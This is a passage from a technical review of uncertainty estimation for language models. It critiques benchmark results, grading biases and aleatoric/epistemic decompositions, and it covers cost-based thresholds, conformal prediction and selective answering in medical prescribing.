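Deg's lead over NumSet in the overall table comes mainly from the calibration measures. Ou and colleagues do not report how they converted counts and entropies into the probabilities that these measures need, and the choice of method matters. On TriviaQA with Qwen3 1.7B, Deg and NumSet have almost the same AUROC, but their ECEs are 0.503 and 0.673.

The conversion also seems to have behaved differently across models. On GSM8K with written reasoning, one token-level score has a Brier score of exactly 0.250 for Qwen3 1.7B, with no margin of error, as happens when every answer gets a probability of 0.5. For Qwen3 4B, its ECE and Brier score both equal the error rate, as they would if every answer got a probability of 1.

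Some of the calibration results are mathematically impossible. Squaring errors before averaging them can't give less than squaring their average, so

Brier ≥ Σₘ (nₘ / N) × (accₘ − confₘ)² ≥ ECE².

The table gives an ECE of 0.381 for EigV on GSM8K with Llama 3.2 1B and direct answers. That ECE requires a Brier score of at least 0.145, but the reported score is 0.070. With Llama 3.2 3B, the minimum is 0.172 and the reported score is 0.117. Both reported Brier scores are identical to those for Deg, which suggests a copying error in EigV's favour.

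Ecc, near the bottom of the table, may have a different mistake, a reversed sign. Its AUROC is below 0.5 in 23 of the 27 tests, and as low as 0.190, whereas a score with no information would fall on either side of 0.5. A reversed sign is more likely because Ecc starts from the same similarities between answers as Deg. Correcting it would raise Ecc's AUROC on TriviaQA with written reasoning to between 0.78 and 0.81.

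The methods did not all score the same answers. On GSM8K with direct answers from Qwen3 1.7B, the AUARC is about 0.02 for most methods but 0.126 for P(True). P(True) ranked those answers worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.375, so good ranking can't explain its higher AUARC. The answers it scored must have been correct far more often than those the other methods scored. The same discrepancy appears for stated confidence, and for both methods with Qwen3 4B.

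These errors don't affect the AUROCs of Deg, NumSet or perplexity, which are the more useful part of the study. But because of them, the overall ranks, and small differences between those ranks, are a poor basis for choosing a method.

### What written reasoning changes

Qwen3 1.7B got about 2% of the GSM8K problems right when it had to answer directly. Fourteen of the 16 methods had an AUROC below 0.5, but with so few correct answers, the margins of error are mostly 0.03 to 0.055. A better ranking would not have helped, because the sensible policy for a model that is wrong about 98% of the time is to withhold all its answers.

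The model's accuracy rose to about 70% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The next table gives the average AUROC over the four open models for direct answers and for answers given after written reasoning.

| Score | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deg | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.57 → 0.81 | 0.56 → 0.55 |
| BSDetector | 0.62 → 0.62 | 0.42 → 0.87 | 0.60 → 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 → 0.82 | 0.53 → 0.69 | 0.52 → 0.43 |
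| Sequence probability | 0.68 → 0.65 | 0.57 → 0.67 | 0.51 → 0.54 |
| Perplexity | 0.69 → 0.64 | 0.51 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.49 |
| P(True) | 0.63 → 0.59 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 0.56 → 0.49 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 → 0.57 | 0.52 → 0.56 | 0.55 → 0.52 |

On TriviaQA, reasoning improved the scores that compare samples but made perplexity a worse measure of uncertainty. Ou and colleagues suggest that reasoning chains vary in length and style, which adds noise to scores built on token probabilities. Most of the tokens in a chain have little to do with whether the final answer is correct. Sequence probability fell ten places in the overall ranking when the models wrote out their reasoning.

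BSDetector, which combines the agreement among a model's answers with the model's self-assessment, had the highest AUROC on GSM8K with all four models, reaching 0.930 with Qwen3 4B. On TriviaQA with the Llama models, it stayed near 0.53, while Deg was above 0.81. P(True) was also close to chance there, so the self-assessments were apparently poor enough to cancel most of the information in the agreement. Combining two signals is safe only after checking that each works on the model in question.

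Semantic entropy gained less than Deg on GSM8K, probably because Ou and colleagues weighted each group of answers by token probabilities. If two 200-token chains reach the same answer with average token probabilities of 0.95 and 0.94, multiplying the probabilities makes the first about eight times as likely as the second, although the difference may come only from phrasing. Counting the answers in each group avoids this problem.

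Two methods designed for reasoning, CoT-UQ and Topo-UQ, did badly. CoT-UQ uses information from the reasoning steps, and Topo-UQ turns several explanations into graphs and measures how much the graphs differ. None of the four versions of CoT-UQ scored above 0.571 on TriviaQA or GSM8K, and Topo-UQ scored below 0.45 on TriviaQA with every model. Ou and colleagues think these methods may be sensitive to answer format and implementation details, so the methods' inventors might get better results.

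Almost no uncertainty method worked on HumanEval, with or without reasoning. Two programs can do the same thing with different code, and an entailment model trained on ordinary sentences is poorly suited to detecting that. Running the sampled programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs would be a more natural test of agreement.

Ou and colleagues report that written reasoning improved ranking on GSM8K by 33% on average. Much of that improvement reflects more accurate answers, because two of their three ranking measures rise with the model's accuracy. With Qwen3 1.7B, for example, the AUROC of Ecc fell from 0.540 to 0.227, while its AUARC rose from 0.027 to 0.498. The comparison on TriviaQA is also imperfect, because the margins of error are about twice as wide with reasoning, which suggests that the researchers tested it on about a quarter as many questions.

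### What small models leave unknown

Models with 1 to 4 billion parameters know less than frontier models, and more of their errors are probably guesses that vary from sample to sample. Larger models may more often repeat a learned mistake.

The results for DeepSeek-V3 on TriviaQA point in that direction. Its ECE, largest calibration gap, AUARC and AUROC for Deg all fit a pattern in which about 91% of the questions got close to the highest possible confidence and the model was wrong on about 21% of those. It was wrong on about 24% of all questions, so roughly four in five of its errors came with nearly complete agreement among the samples. Deg can't distinguish those errors from correct answers, which explains its AUROC of only 0.573. This pattern is an inference from summary figures, and some of the apparent errors may be correct answers that the grading rule rejected.

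Agreement was more informative about DeepSeek-V3's maths. On GSM8K, Deg reached 0.685 and BSDetector 0.810. Ou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 only on direct answers, so their study has no result for a large model that reasons before it answers, which is how most people now use frontier models. The closest evidence is from Del and colleagues, who tested reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and found that combining agreement with stated confidence worked better than using either alone.

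Larger models may be better at judging their own answers. Ou and colleagues found that stated confidence, P(True) and BSDetector performed about 7% to 10% better on the larger model in each family. On TriviaQA, P(True)'s score rose from 0.650 on the smaller Qwen model to 0.858 on the larger one, but fell from 0.523 to 0.487 between the smaller and larger Llama models. Two sizes per family are too few to predict how these methods would perform on models a hundred times larger.

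Ou and colleagues propose a "scaling law" for uncertainty. They found that larger models had lower average uncertainty and higher accuracy, and concluded that larger models "tend to be better calibrated". But lower uncertainty doesn't imply better calibration. If a model's samples all agree on nine questions in ten, its average uncertainty is low. If it is wrong on a fifth of those questions, though, treating agreement as a probability gives 100% confidence in answers that are right only 80% of the time.

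### How grading can pick the winner

Every AUROC depends on a correctness function, which is the rule, model or person that labels each answer right or wrong. Liang and colleagues point out that papers often don't state which function they used, and then compare results obtained with different ones. The choice matters little for HumanEval, where unit tests run the program, or for GSM8K, where software can compare two numbers. It matters most for TriviaQA, but Ou and colleagues do not report which rule they used there.

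Exact match counts "Warsaw, Poland" as wrong if the reference answer is "Warsaw". Word-overlap measures, such as the commonly used ROUGE-L, are more lenient. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, calculates what fraction of each text it makes up, and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. Against the reference "Warsaw", the answer "She was born in Warsaw" scores 0.33, and "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" scores 0.29. With a threshold of 0.3, the first counts as correct and the second as wrong, only because the second has one more word.

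The opposite error, accepting a wrong answer, occurs when the reference is a full sentence. The answer "Marie Curie was born in Paris" shares five of its six words with the reference "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", so it scores 0.83 and passes.

Grading errors that are unrelated to the uncertainty score make every method look worse but don't change how the methods rank. If half the answers are correct and the grader mislabels a random 10% of the correct answers and 10% of the incorrect ones, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74, and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Labelling more answers won't restore the true values.

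Grading errors that depend on answer length can change how methods rank. Suppose a model gives 500 short and 500 long answers, and 70% of each are correct. The grader marks all 350 correct short answers as correct, but only 175 of the 350 correct long ones. A score that gives every short answer 0.9 and every long answer 0.5 contains no information about correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. With the grader's labels, 67% of the "correct" answers are short, compared with 32% of the "wrong" ones, and the AUROC rises to 0.675. Sequence probability falls with length, so its AUROC would be inflated in the same way.

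Santilli and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show by derivation and experiment that any bias a score shares with the correctness function shifts the AUROC consistently in one direction. They call length the most severe case and report that it already affects benchmarks. The shift can also lower a score's AUROC, as it would for sequence probability if the grader favoured long, detailed answers.

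Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how the way answers are scored affects the results of methods for detecting hallucinations in question answering. When they replaced word overlap with a language model judge, which they had validated against human labels, every method's performance dropped steeply. Answer length alone could match complex detectors, which is a reason to include it as a baseline in any test. They tested only some models and datasets, and acknowledge that a judge model has biases of its own.

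These findings weaken some of the best-known results for sampling. Kuhn and colleagues graded answers by word overlap when they introduced semantic entropy, so their AUROCs may be too high. The later *Nature* paper and most recent tests used newer models and different grading rules, so it is hard to say how much of any difference in results comes from the grading.

A judge model can create a shared bias unrelated to length. Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary or writing style could influence both a judge and a model's stated confidence. Xia and colleagues' test is particularly exposed to shared bias because Llama 3.1 8B generated the answers, rated its own confidence and graded the answers. The same error may lead it to state high confidence in a false answer and then grade that answer as correct. Giving the judge a reference answer reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

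This could explain the odd result on SimpleQA. The two scores that did best there, stated confidence and P(True), both have the model judge its own answer. The questions are also so obscure that a small model acting as judge knows too little to correct its mistakes. Regrading the answers by hand or with a stronger model would show whether the ranking of the scores changes. The same check is worth making before relying on any test in which one model both answers and grades.

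### Where the comparisons agree

In both large comparisons, scores that use an entailment model to compare samples ranked at or near the top for free-text trivia and for maths with written reasoning. The maths result is the stronger evidence because software could check the final number in Ou and colleagues' test, so wording and length had little influence on the labels. The maths result also covers four models from two families.

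The comparisons also support the simplest way of using those samples, which is to count answers. NumSet had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 23 of the 24 tests on open models, and in Xia and colleagues' test, the version of semantic entropy that only counts answers had the best AUARC on TriviaQA. Kuhn and colleagues had found the reverse, but they used an older model, short answers and word-overlap grading. For a current model that writes out its reasoning, adding token probabilities to the count seems to help little and may make the results worse.

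Self-assessment is less predictable. It did well on multiple-choice questions in Xia and colleagues' test and, with GPT-4.1, in Mbacke and colleagues' test. On free text, it got the best score with Qwen3 4B but did no better than chance with Llama 3.2 3B. It takes only a single request, so a team can use a few hundred labelled answers to check whether it works in their case.

The evidence on perplexity conflicts most. In the test of CoCoA, perplexity beat Deg on question answering with Llama 3.1 8B. Xia and colleagues found it among the weakest scores on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same model trained as an assistant. The two tests used different measures, questions and grading, so this training may not fully explain the conflict. But that explanation fits the finding that training on human feedback made GPT-4's token probabilities less well calibrated. A result for a pretrained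 model is therefore weak evidence about the assistant built from it.

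## Finding out what the uncertainty is about

An uncertainty score can rank answers well without showing what to do about a doubtful one. Suppose a model answers three questions ten times each, and the answers to each question split evenly between two. "Who is the president of this country?" gets two names because the user didn't say which country, so the software should prompt for it. A question about an obscure battle gets two dates because the model never learned the right one, so a search would help. "Name a princess in *Frozen*" gets Elsa and Anna, both correct, so no action is needed. Semantic entropy is 1 bit in all three cases. Differences in wording alone also need no action, but grouping answers by meaning already removes most of them.

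Liu and colleagues list "interpretability deficits" among the field's open challenges, writing that users struggle to tell whether uncertainty comes from an ambiguous input, a gap in knowledge or the randomness of decoding. This problem is separate from mechanistic interpretability. A nurse who reads "the dose depends on the patient's weight" knows what to do next without understanding the model's hidden states. A researcher could trace a low confidence score to particular attention heads and still not know whether to rephrase the question or look up the answer.

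### Splitting the total between models

The classical approach splits the entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction into two parts. It treats the average entropy of the individual models' predictions as aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between the models, which is the mutual information between the answer and the weights, as epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose one model gives Warsaw a probability of 0.9 and Paris 0.1 as Marie Curie's birthplace, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The averaged prediction is 0.6 and 0.4, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. The two models' own entropies are 0.47 and 0.88 bits, which average 0.68, so disagreement accounts for the remaining 0.30 (figures are rounded). Curie had only one birthplace, so all of this uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, yet the formula counts the average entropy, about 70% of the total, as irreducible. *Decomposing Uncertainty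 for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains that the two terms match the two kinds of uncertainty only under certain assumptions, for instance when every model has learned the true distribution of answers.

The formula also needs a distribution over models, which in practice means several sets of weights that all fit the training data. Few teams have these, and customers of a closed model can't get them. With one set of weights, the disagreement term is always zero, so all uncertainty counts as aleatoric, even when the model is purely guessing. As a substitute that needs no training, Hou and colleagues gave ChatGPT five different sets of worked examples and treated each set as a separate model. The term meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty averaged 0.13 for both ambiguous and clear questions.

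Using several real models doesn't guarantee that the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated cleanly either. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, cite tests of many methods, including ensembles of image classifiers, in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. With correlations that high, having both estimates gives a user little more information than having one.

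### Varying the question instead of the weights

Hou and colleagues keep the weights fixed and vary the reading of the question. In their method, input clarification ensembling, a language model first writes several clarifications C, such as "'This country' refers to the US". The software adds each clarification to the question, samples answers to each version and groups them by meaning. The total entropy then splits into

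H[y | x] = I[y; C | x] + E_C H[y | x, C].

This has the same form as the classical formula, but the mutual information now measures ambiguity, because it is large when the answer depends on which reading the user meant. The other term is the uncertainty that remains after clarification.

Suppose the two clarifications are the US and France. The model always gives the same name for the US, while for France it gives one name 90% of the time and another 10%. Averaged over both clarifications, the three names have shares of 50%, 45% and 5%, and the entropy is 1.23 bits. The entropy within each clarification averages 0.23 bits, so ambiguity accounts for the remaining 1 bit. Naming the country would remove that 1 bit, and a search might remove the other 0.23 bits.

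Hou and colleagues tested how well the ambiguity term separates ambiguous inputs from clear ones, with GPT-3.5 answering. They used 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of search queries that annotators had checked for ambiguity, and AmbigInst, a set of instructions that they generated with ChatGPT. The AUROCs were:

| Score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Asking the model whether the input is ambiguous | 0.550 | 0.579 |
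| Clarification ensembling | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Clarification ensembling with the datasets' own clarifications | 0.898 | 0.967 |

The last row is an upper limit, since new questions don't come with ready-made clarifications. The gap between it and the row above suggests that the hard part is noticing what needs clarifying. For example, it is easy to overlook that the lowest number on the FM dial depends on the country.

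With five clarifications and ten samples for each, the method needs 50 answers per question, more than most sampling-based methods. But the software can then let the user choose among the clarifications. When Hou and colleagues clarified the already clarified questions again, the ambiguity term fell sharply, as it should.

They count uncertainty as aleatoric only when it comes from an unclear input, which is wrong for the *Frozen* question. That question needs no clarification, so the answers still split evenly between Elsa and Anna within each reading. The full bit of uncertainty then ends up in the second term, where it looks like missing knowledge.

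### Questions with several right answers

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, study clear questions with several valid answers, such as which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. They call this ambiguity too, but clarifying the question would not remove it. They write p* for the true distribution over valid answers and p for the model's distribution, and define epistemic uncertainty as the distance between the two:

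KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p* ln(p* / p).

When only one answer is right, epistemic uncertainty equals −ln of the probability the model gives that answer. A widely spread prediction must then be poor. If no answer gets a probability above 0.4, neither does the right one, so epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.92 nats. Low entropy usually indicates low epistemic uncertainty, provided the model rarely gives a wrong answer high probability. This helps explain why comparing sampled answers works on trivia.

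Tomov and colleagues prove that when a question can have several right answers, no formula based only on the model's distribution can distinguish knowledge from ignorance. For any prediction over K answers, the true distribution might match the prediction exactly, which makes epistemic uncertainty zero. Or the only right answer might be the one the model considers least likely. That answer has a probability of at most 1/K, so epistemic uncertainty is at least ln K. Comparing models doesn't solve the problem. Three models that each put all their probability on a different answer disagree as much as possible, but their average is exactly right if the three answers are equally valid.

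To test this, they estimated the true distribution of answers to each question by counting how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the question's keywords. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", heat, fuel and oxygen had 31, 32 and 25 mentions, or 35%, 36% and 29%. They did this for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA. They tested base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher score also has the higher epistemic uncertainty. This measure is similar to AUROC and is averaged over the six models.

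| Score | TriviaQA, one right answer | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Sequence probability | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Probe, a small neural network | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Semantic entropy's score fell most with the base version of Gemma, from 0.91 on TriviaQA to 0.55 on MAQA. On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, many scores showed the opposite of the expected relationship, with higher entropy accompanying better knowledge.

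The theory is sound, but the experiment tests whether a score reflects a model's fit to a distribution of answers, which many users don't need to know. A model that always answers "heat" to the fire-triangle question is always right, yet by this definition its epistemic uncertainty is infinite because it gives fuel and oxygen no probability. Tomov and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has shown that models would approach Wikipedia's frequencies with unlimited data. The results are therefore weaker evidence about whether a score catches wrong answers.

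### One question in three versions

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues avoid this difficulty in *Why Don't You Know?* (April 2026) by accepting any valid answer as correct. Their dataset has 539 sets of three related questions, which GPT-5 drafted and people checked. One question in each set is clear and has a single answer, such as which club was the first to win the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup. Another leaves out something essential, for example by replacing the names of the competitions with "those tournaments". The third is clear but has several right answers, like "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Because the questions in each set share a subject and style, differences in the scores are more likely to come from the type of uncertainty.

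They tested 16 methods on GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. For unclear questions, only a reply that asked for clarification, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer counted as correct. The table gives prediction-rejection ratios, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged over the five models.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | Mix of clear and unclear questions |
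|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |
| CoCoA, with token entropy | 0.605 | 0.413 | 0.453 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 |
| Deg | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 |

On average, all 16 methods did worse on questions with several right answers and on unclear questions. When a question has several right answers, good answers look doubtful because the probability is split among them. If four are equally likely, each has a probability of only 0.25, and ten samples will rarely agree. On unclear questions, the models often picked one reading and stuck to it, which made bad answers look reliable. Their uncertainty was lower on these questions than on ordinary wrong answers. Changing the threshold for accepting answers can't fix both problems, since a looser one accepts more of the valid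 answers but also more answers to unclear questions.

The results behind these averages differ widely between models. When questions had several right answers instead of one, semantic entropy's ratio fell from 0.743 to 0.237 on Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.454 to 0.252 on GPT-4.1. It hardly changed on Qwen2.5 14B and rose from 0.611 to 0.640 on Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models may have learned more of the valid answers and so vary more among them, which would make the problem worse for users of frontier models. The GPT-4.1 figures are rough, though, because the model made only 28 errors on single-answer questions and 44 on those with several answers.

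The models almost never asked for clarification. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate, 3.5%, and three of the five never did. Goloburda and colleagues describe these as uninstructed answers, but their prompt told the models to reply in one sentence and "Provide only the answer". That discourages clarifying questions, so the low rates are weak evidence about how an ordinary chat assistant behaves. The study also didn't test reasoning models, which might detect a missing detail before they answer.

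### The dispute over categories

Shorinwa and colleagues keep the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The best argument for it is that it separates uncertainty that more training could remove (epistemic) from uncertainty that it couldn't (aleatoric), which a developer needs to know before paying for more data. Kirchhof and colleagues criticize the distinction but concede that it remains useful during training, particularly for choosing which examples to label next, and that the terms quickly convey what a method is for.

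Liu and colleagues consider the pair insufficient and add four sources: input, reasoning, parameters and prediction. Each corresponds to something people can change, such as the prompt, the reasoning steps, the training or the sampling method. Prediction uncertainty is the weak category because they define it as variation between sampled answers, which any of the other three sources can cause. Of the 35 entries in their table of methods, 21 fall only under prediction and three under input. Most methods are therefore categorized by where the variation appears rather than by what caused it.

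Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, drop the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They argue that it is often unclear, that many applications don't need it, and that researchers calculate the probabilities in the same way for both kinds. They instead divide uncertainty by source into the wording of the prompt, the decoding, and the interpretation of the answer by a reader or a judge model. An analyst can hold two of these fixed and vary the third, for example by asking for the capital of Scotland in several phrasings with the same random seed. This makes the categories easy to measure, but there is no separate category for missing knowledge.

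Kirchhof and colleagues go further and argue that the standard definitions contradict one another. Suppose a learner has narrowed a yes-or-no question down to two models, one certain of yes and the other certain of no. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement among plausible models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still plausible, because only two remain. If it means distance from the training data, the example doesn't include enough information to determine it.

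Conversation makes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty even harder to separate. Nobody can answer "Who is the president of this country?" from the text alone, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. But a chatbot can reduce it by asking which country the user means, which makes it epistemic. Liang and colleagues also accept that the distinction depends on the information available, and they set it aside in their survey.

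The contradictions are a reason for anyone choosing a method to define each category of uncertainty by what reduces it. A score meant to measure missing knowledge should fall when the model receives a document containing the answer. Semantic entropy fell when Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B such passages, and the ambiguity term fell when Hou and colleagues clarified their questions. A score that passes its test may still respond to other kinds of uncertainty, as semantic entropy does to ambiguity. A team therefore also has to try the other remedies and check that the score stays roughly the same.

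### How people read numbers and words

Even a correct account of the uncertainty is useful only if the reader understands it. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews more than fifty years of research showing that people attach very different numbers to the same expressions of uncertainty. Negative wording makes those numbers less precise. The numbers people give for five phrases, from "very likely" through "possible" to "very unlikely", overlap enough between studies for the phrases to form a standard scale.

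*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches a model's hedges to its confidence using published averages of the probabilities people take 35 expressions to mean. These averages can mislead an individual reader. If half of readers take "likely" to mean 60% and the other half 90%, the average is 75%, which is off by 15 points for every reader.

Readers also respond to features unrelated to uncertainty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations of different lengths. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident whether or not the answers were right. When the wording of the explanations matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence came closer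 to the model's, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A long, assured explanation displayed next to a good uncertainty score can therefore undo the score's benefit.

Percentages are less vague than words, but Kirchhof and colleagues warn that people may trust an answer blindly once the percentage is high enough. They recommend numbers for software, which can compare them with a threshold, and text for people, preferably text that describes the competing possibilities and what would decide between them.

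The weakness of the signals that are easiest to read is that the model writes them itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence imitates the language of the training data and reflects neither aleatoric nor epistemic uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which stated confidence in explanations averaged 94% regardless of their quality. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) found that most models hedge unreliably, although careful prompting made hedges competitive with other signals.

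But the easiest signals are sometimes among the more reliable. In Goloburda and colleagues' test, stated confidence ranked second of 16 methods on clear questions with one answer, though last on those with several. On a mix of clear and unclear questions, it ranked first for Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.3 70B. A reader who sees only "90%" can't tell how reliable it is, because that depends on the model and the type of question.

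A signal can also be easy to read without relying on the model's description of itself. Software that has already sampled and grouped ten answers can show the groups, such as six for Warsaw, three for Paris and one for Vienna. The groups often suggest how to resolve the uncertainty. If the answers name presidents of different countries, the question may have been unclear, but if they give different dates for the same battle, the date probably needs to be looked up.

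## Turning a score into a decision

Once software has a score for an answer, it can release the answer, refer it to a person, search for evidence, ask the user a question or use more computation. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and on the drawbacks of each action.

A team that can check only a fixed number of answers just needs a score that ranks them well. In the 1,000-answer example used to explain ranking and calibration, a team that checks the 400 lowest-scored answers finds the same errors with Score B whether or not it recalibrates the score.

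### Setting a threshold from costs

A team that pays for each check has to compare that price with the expected cost of an error. Let an error cost L and a check cost k, and suppose that a check always finds and corrects the error. Releasing an answer with confidence p costs (1 − p) × L on average, so the team should release it when

p > 1 − k/L.

If an error costs 4 and a check costs 1, the threshold is 0.75. Applied to the 1,000 answers, this rule gives:

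| Score | Answers released | Answers checked | Errors released | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A, 0.70 for every answer | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Score B, 0.99 or 0.80 | 1,000 | 0 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Score B, recalibrated to 0.95 or 0.325 | 600 | 400 | 30 | 520 |

Score A sends every answer to be checked. Taking Score B at face value costs even more, because its inflated 0.80 is above the threshold and those answers go unchecked.

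A team with labelled answers could skip recalibration and try several thresholds on Score B directly. Any threshold between 0.80 and 0.99 gives the same cost of 520. But a threshold chosen this way suits only one pair of error and checking costs, while calibrated probabilities let the team use the same score for questions with different stakes. For example, if an error in a drug dose costs 40, the rule requires a confidence of 0.975. The 600 answers with a raw score of 0.99 would pass, but their recalibrated confidence is only 0.95. Releasing them would cost 1,200 in errors, twice the cost of checking them.

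Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer is right with probability h, the threshold becomes h − k/L. With h = 0.9 and the original costs, it falls from 0.75 to 0.65, because review is less valuable when the reviewer can be wrong.

Deciding whether to search or sample again also requires an estimate of how much doing so would improve the answer. At 60% confidence, releasing an answer costs 1.6 on average and checking it costs 1. If a search costs 0.1 and raises the chance of a correct answer to 80%, searching and then releasing costs 0.9 on average, which is the best of the three options. The confidence score supplies only the 60%, so a team has to measure how much searching helps. A search will not help if the question was ambiguous.

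### Conformal prediction

Some teams can't put a price on an error but can state how many they will tolerate. Conformal prediction turns that limit into a threshold. For multiple-choice questions and an error rate of 10%, it works as follows:

1. Collect 99 questions with known answers, separate from any data used to build the score.
2. For each question, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct option. High values mean that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
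3. Sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. With n questions and an error rate α, the position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new question, keep every option whose own value is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.85, so the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, the software returns the first two. If the model gives one option a probability of 0.97, the software returns only that option.

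If the new question comes from the same source as the 99, the value of its correct option is equally likely to fall at any rank when all 100 values are ordered. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct option. This holds even if the model is poor or its score is uncalibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets.

Zhang and colleagues describe this guarantee as independent of the data distribution. It holds for any distribution, but the calibration questions and the new questions must come from the same one. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration questions, the actual share of answer sets that contain the right answer will typically differ from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with 999 by about 1.

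The guarantee is also an average over questions. If 80% of a hospital's questions are routine and 20% concern rare diseases, coverage of 97.5% on the routine questions and 60% on the rare ones averages 90%, which meets the guarantee. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts for the difficulty of each prompt, which keeps the average guarantee and makes coverage more even across prompts.

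The error rate for the answers a system releases can also differ from the error rate for its sets. Suppose the sets miss the right answer for 100 of 1,000 questions, or 10%, and a team releases an answer only when the set contains one option, which happens for 500 questions. If 80 of the 100 misses are among those 500, 16% of the released answers are wrong.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) directly controls the error rate among released answers with a procedure called Learn-then-Test. It chooses candidate thresholds on one half of the labelled data and tests them on the other half, from the strictest to the loosest. A threshold passes if the upper limit on its error rate, at 90% confidence, is below 10%, and testing stops at the first failure. For example, a threshold that releases 100 answers passes with at most five errors, while one that releases 22 passes only with no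 errors.

#### Open-ended text

Free text has no list of options, so the set has to come from sampled answers, and all of them may be wrong. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) identifies this as the weakness of earlier methods, which assumed that at least one sampled answer would be acceptable. If all ten sampled answers are unacceptable for 15% of questions, no rule for choosing among them can achieve 90% coverage. The team must then draw more samples or accept a higher error rate.

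For models without token probabilities, Zhang and colleagues describe methods that replace exact matching with similarity in meaning, which also changes what "contains the correct answer" means. The methods' guarantee is only as reliable as the model or rule that judges whether two answers are equivalent.

Software can remove low-confidence claims from a long text. To choose the cutoff, it can use 99 labelled biographies, recording for each the highest confidence given to any false claim, or zero if every claim is true. If the 90th smallest of these values is 0.80, removing every claim with a confidence of 0.80 or less from a new biography leaves no false claims at least 90% of the time. Removing every claim would also satisfy this guarantee, and a score that ranks claims badly will lead to nearly all of them being removed. Users therefore need to know how many true claims remain.

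### Errors avoided and correct answers lost

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested selective answering in medicine, where errors are serious and specialists' time is scarce. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used notes from children's visits to two Ugandan referral centres. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b predicted which combination of epilepsy drugs the doctor had prescribed. The system learned instructions from 50 patients at the first centre and kept five versions of those instructions. Its confidence in a prescription is the weighted support for that prescription across the five versions.

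Their published accuracy and coverage figures translate into the following results per 1,000 visits, subject to rounding:

| Predictions released | First centre: errors avoided | First centre: correct answers lost | Second centre: errors avoided | Second centre: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 0.85 or more | 222 of 300 | 218 of 700 | 205 of 250 | 235 of 750 |
| Most confident half | 250 of 300 | 250 of 700 | 225 of 250 | 275 of 750 |
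| Most confident quarter | 290 of 300 | 460 of 700 | 248 of 250 | 503 of 750 |

If one released error were as bad as four checks, releasing the most confident half and checking the rest would be equivalent to 700 checks at the first centre and 600 at the second, compared with 1,000 for checking everything at either. Releasing only the most confident quarter instead of half avoids few further errors and sends more than 200 more correct answers to be checked.

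The results held up at the second centre, which had different doctors and prescribing patterns. But Rajesh and colleagues chose the thresholds in hindsight, and "correct" means only that the model agreed with the doctor. The model also predicted single drugs far better than combinations, so specialists would probably be left with the complicated cases.

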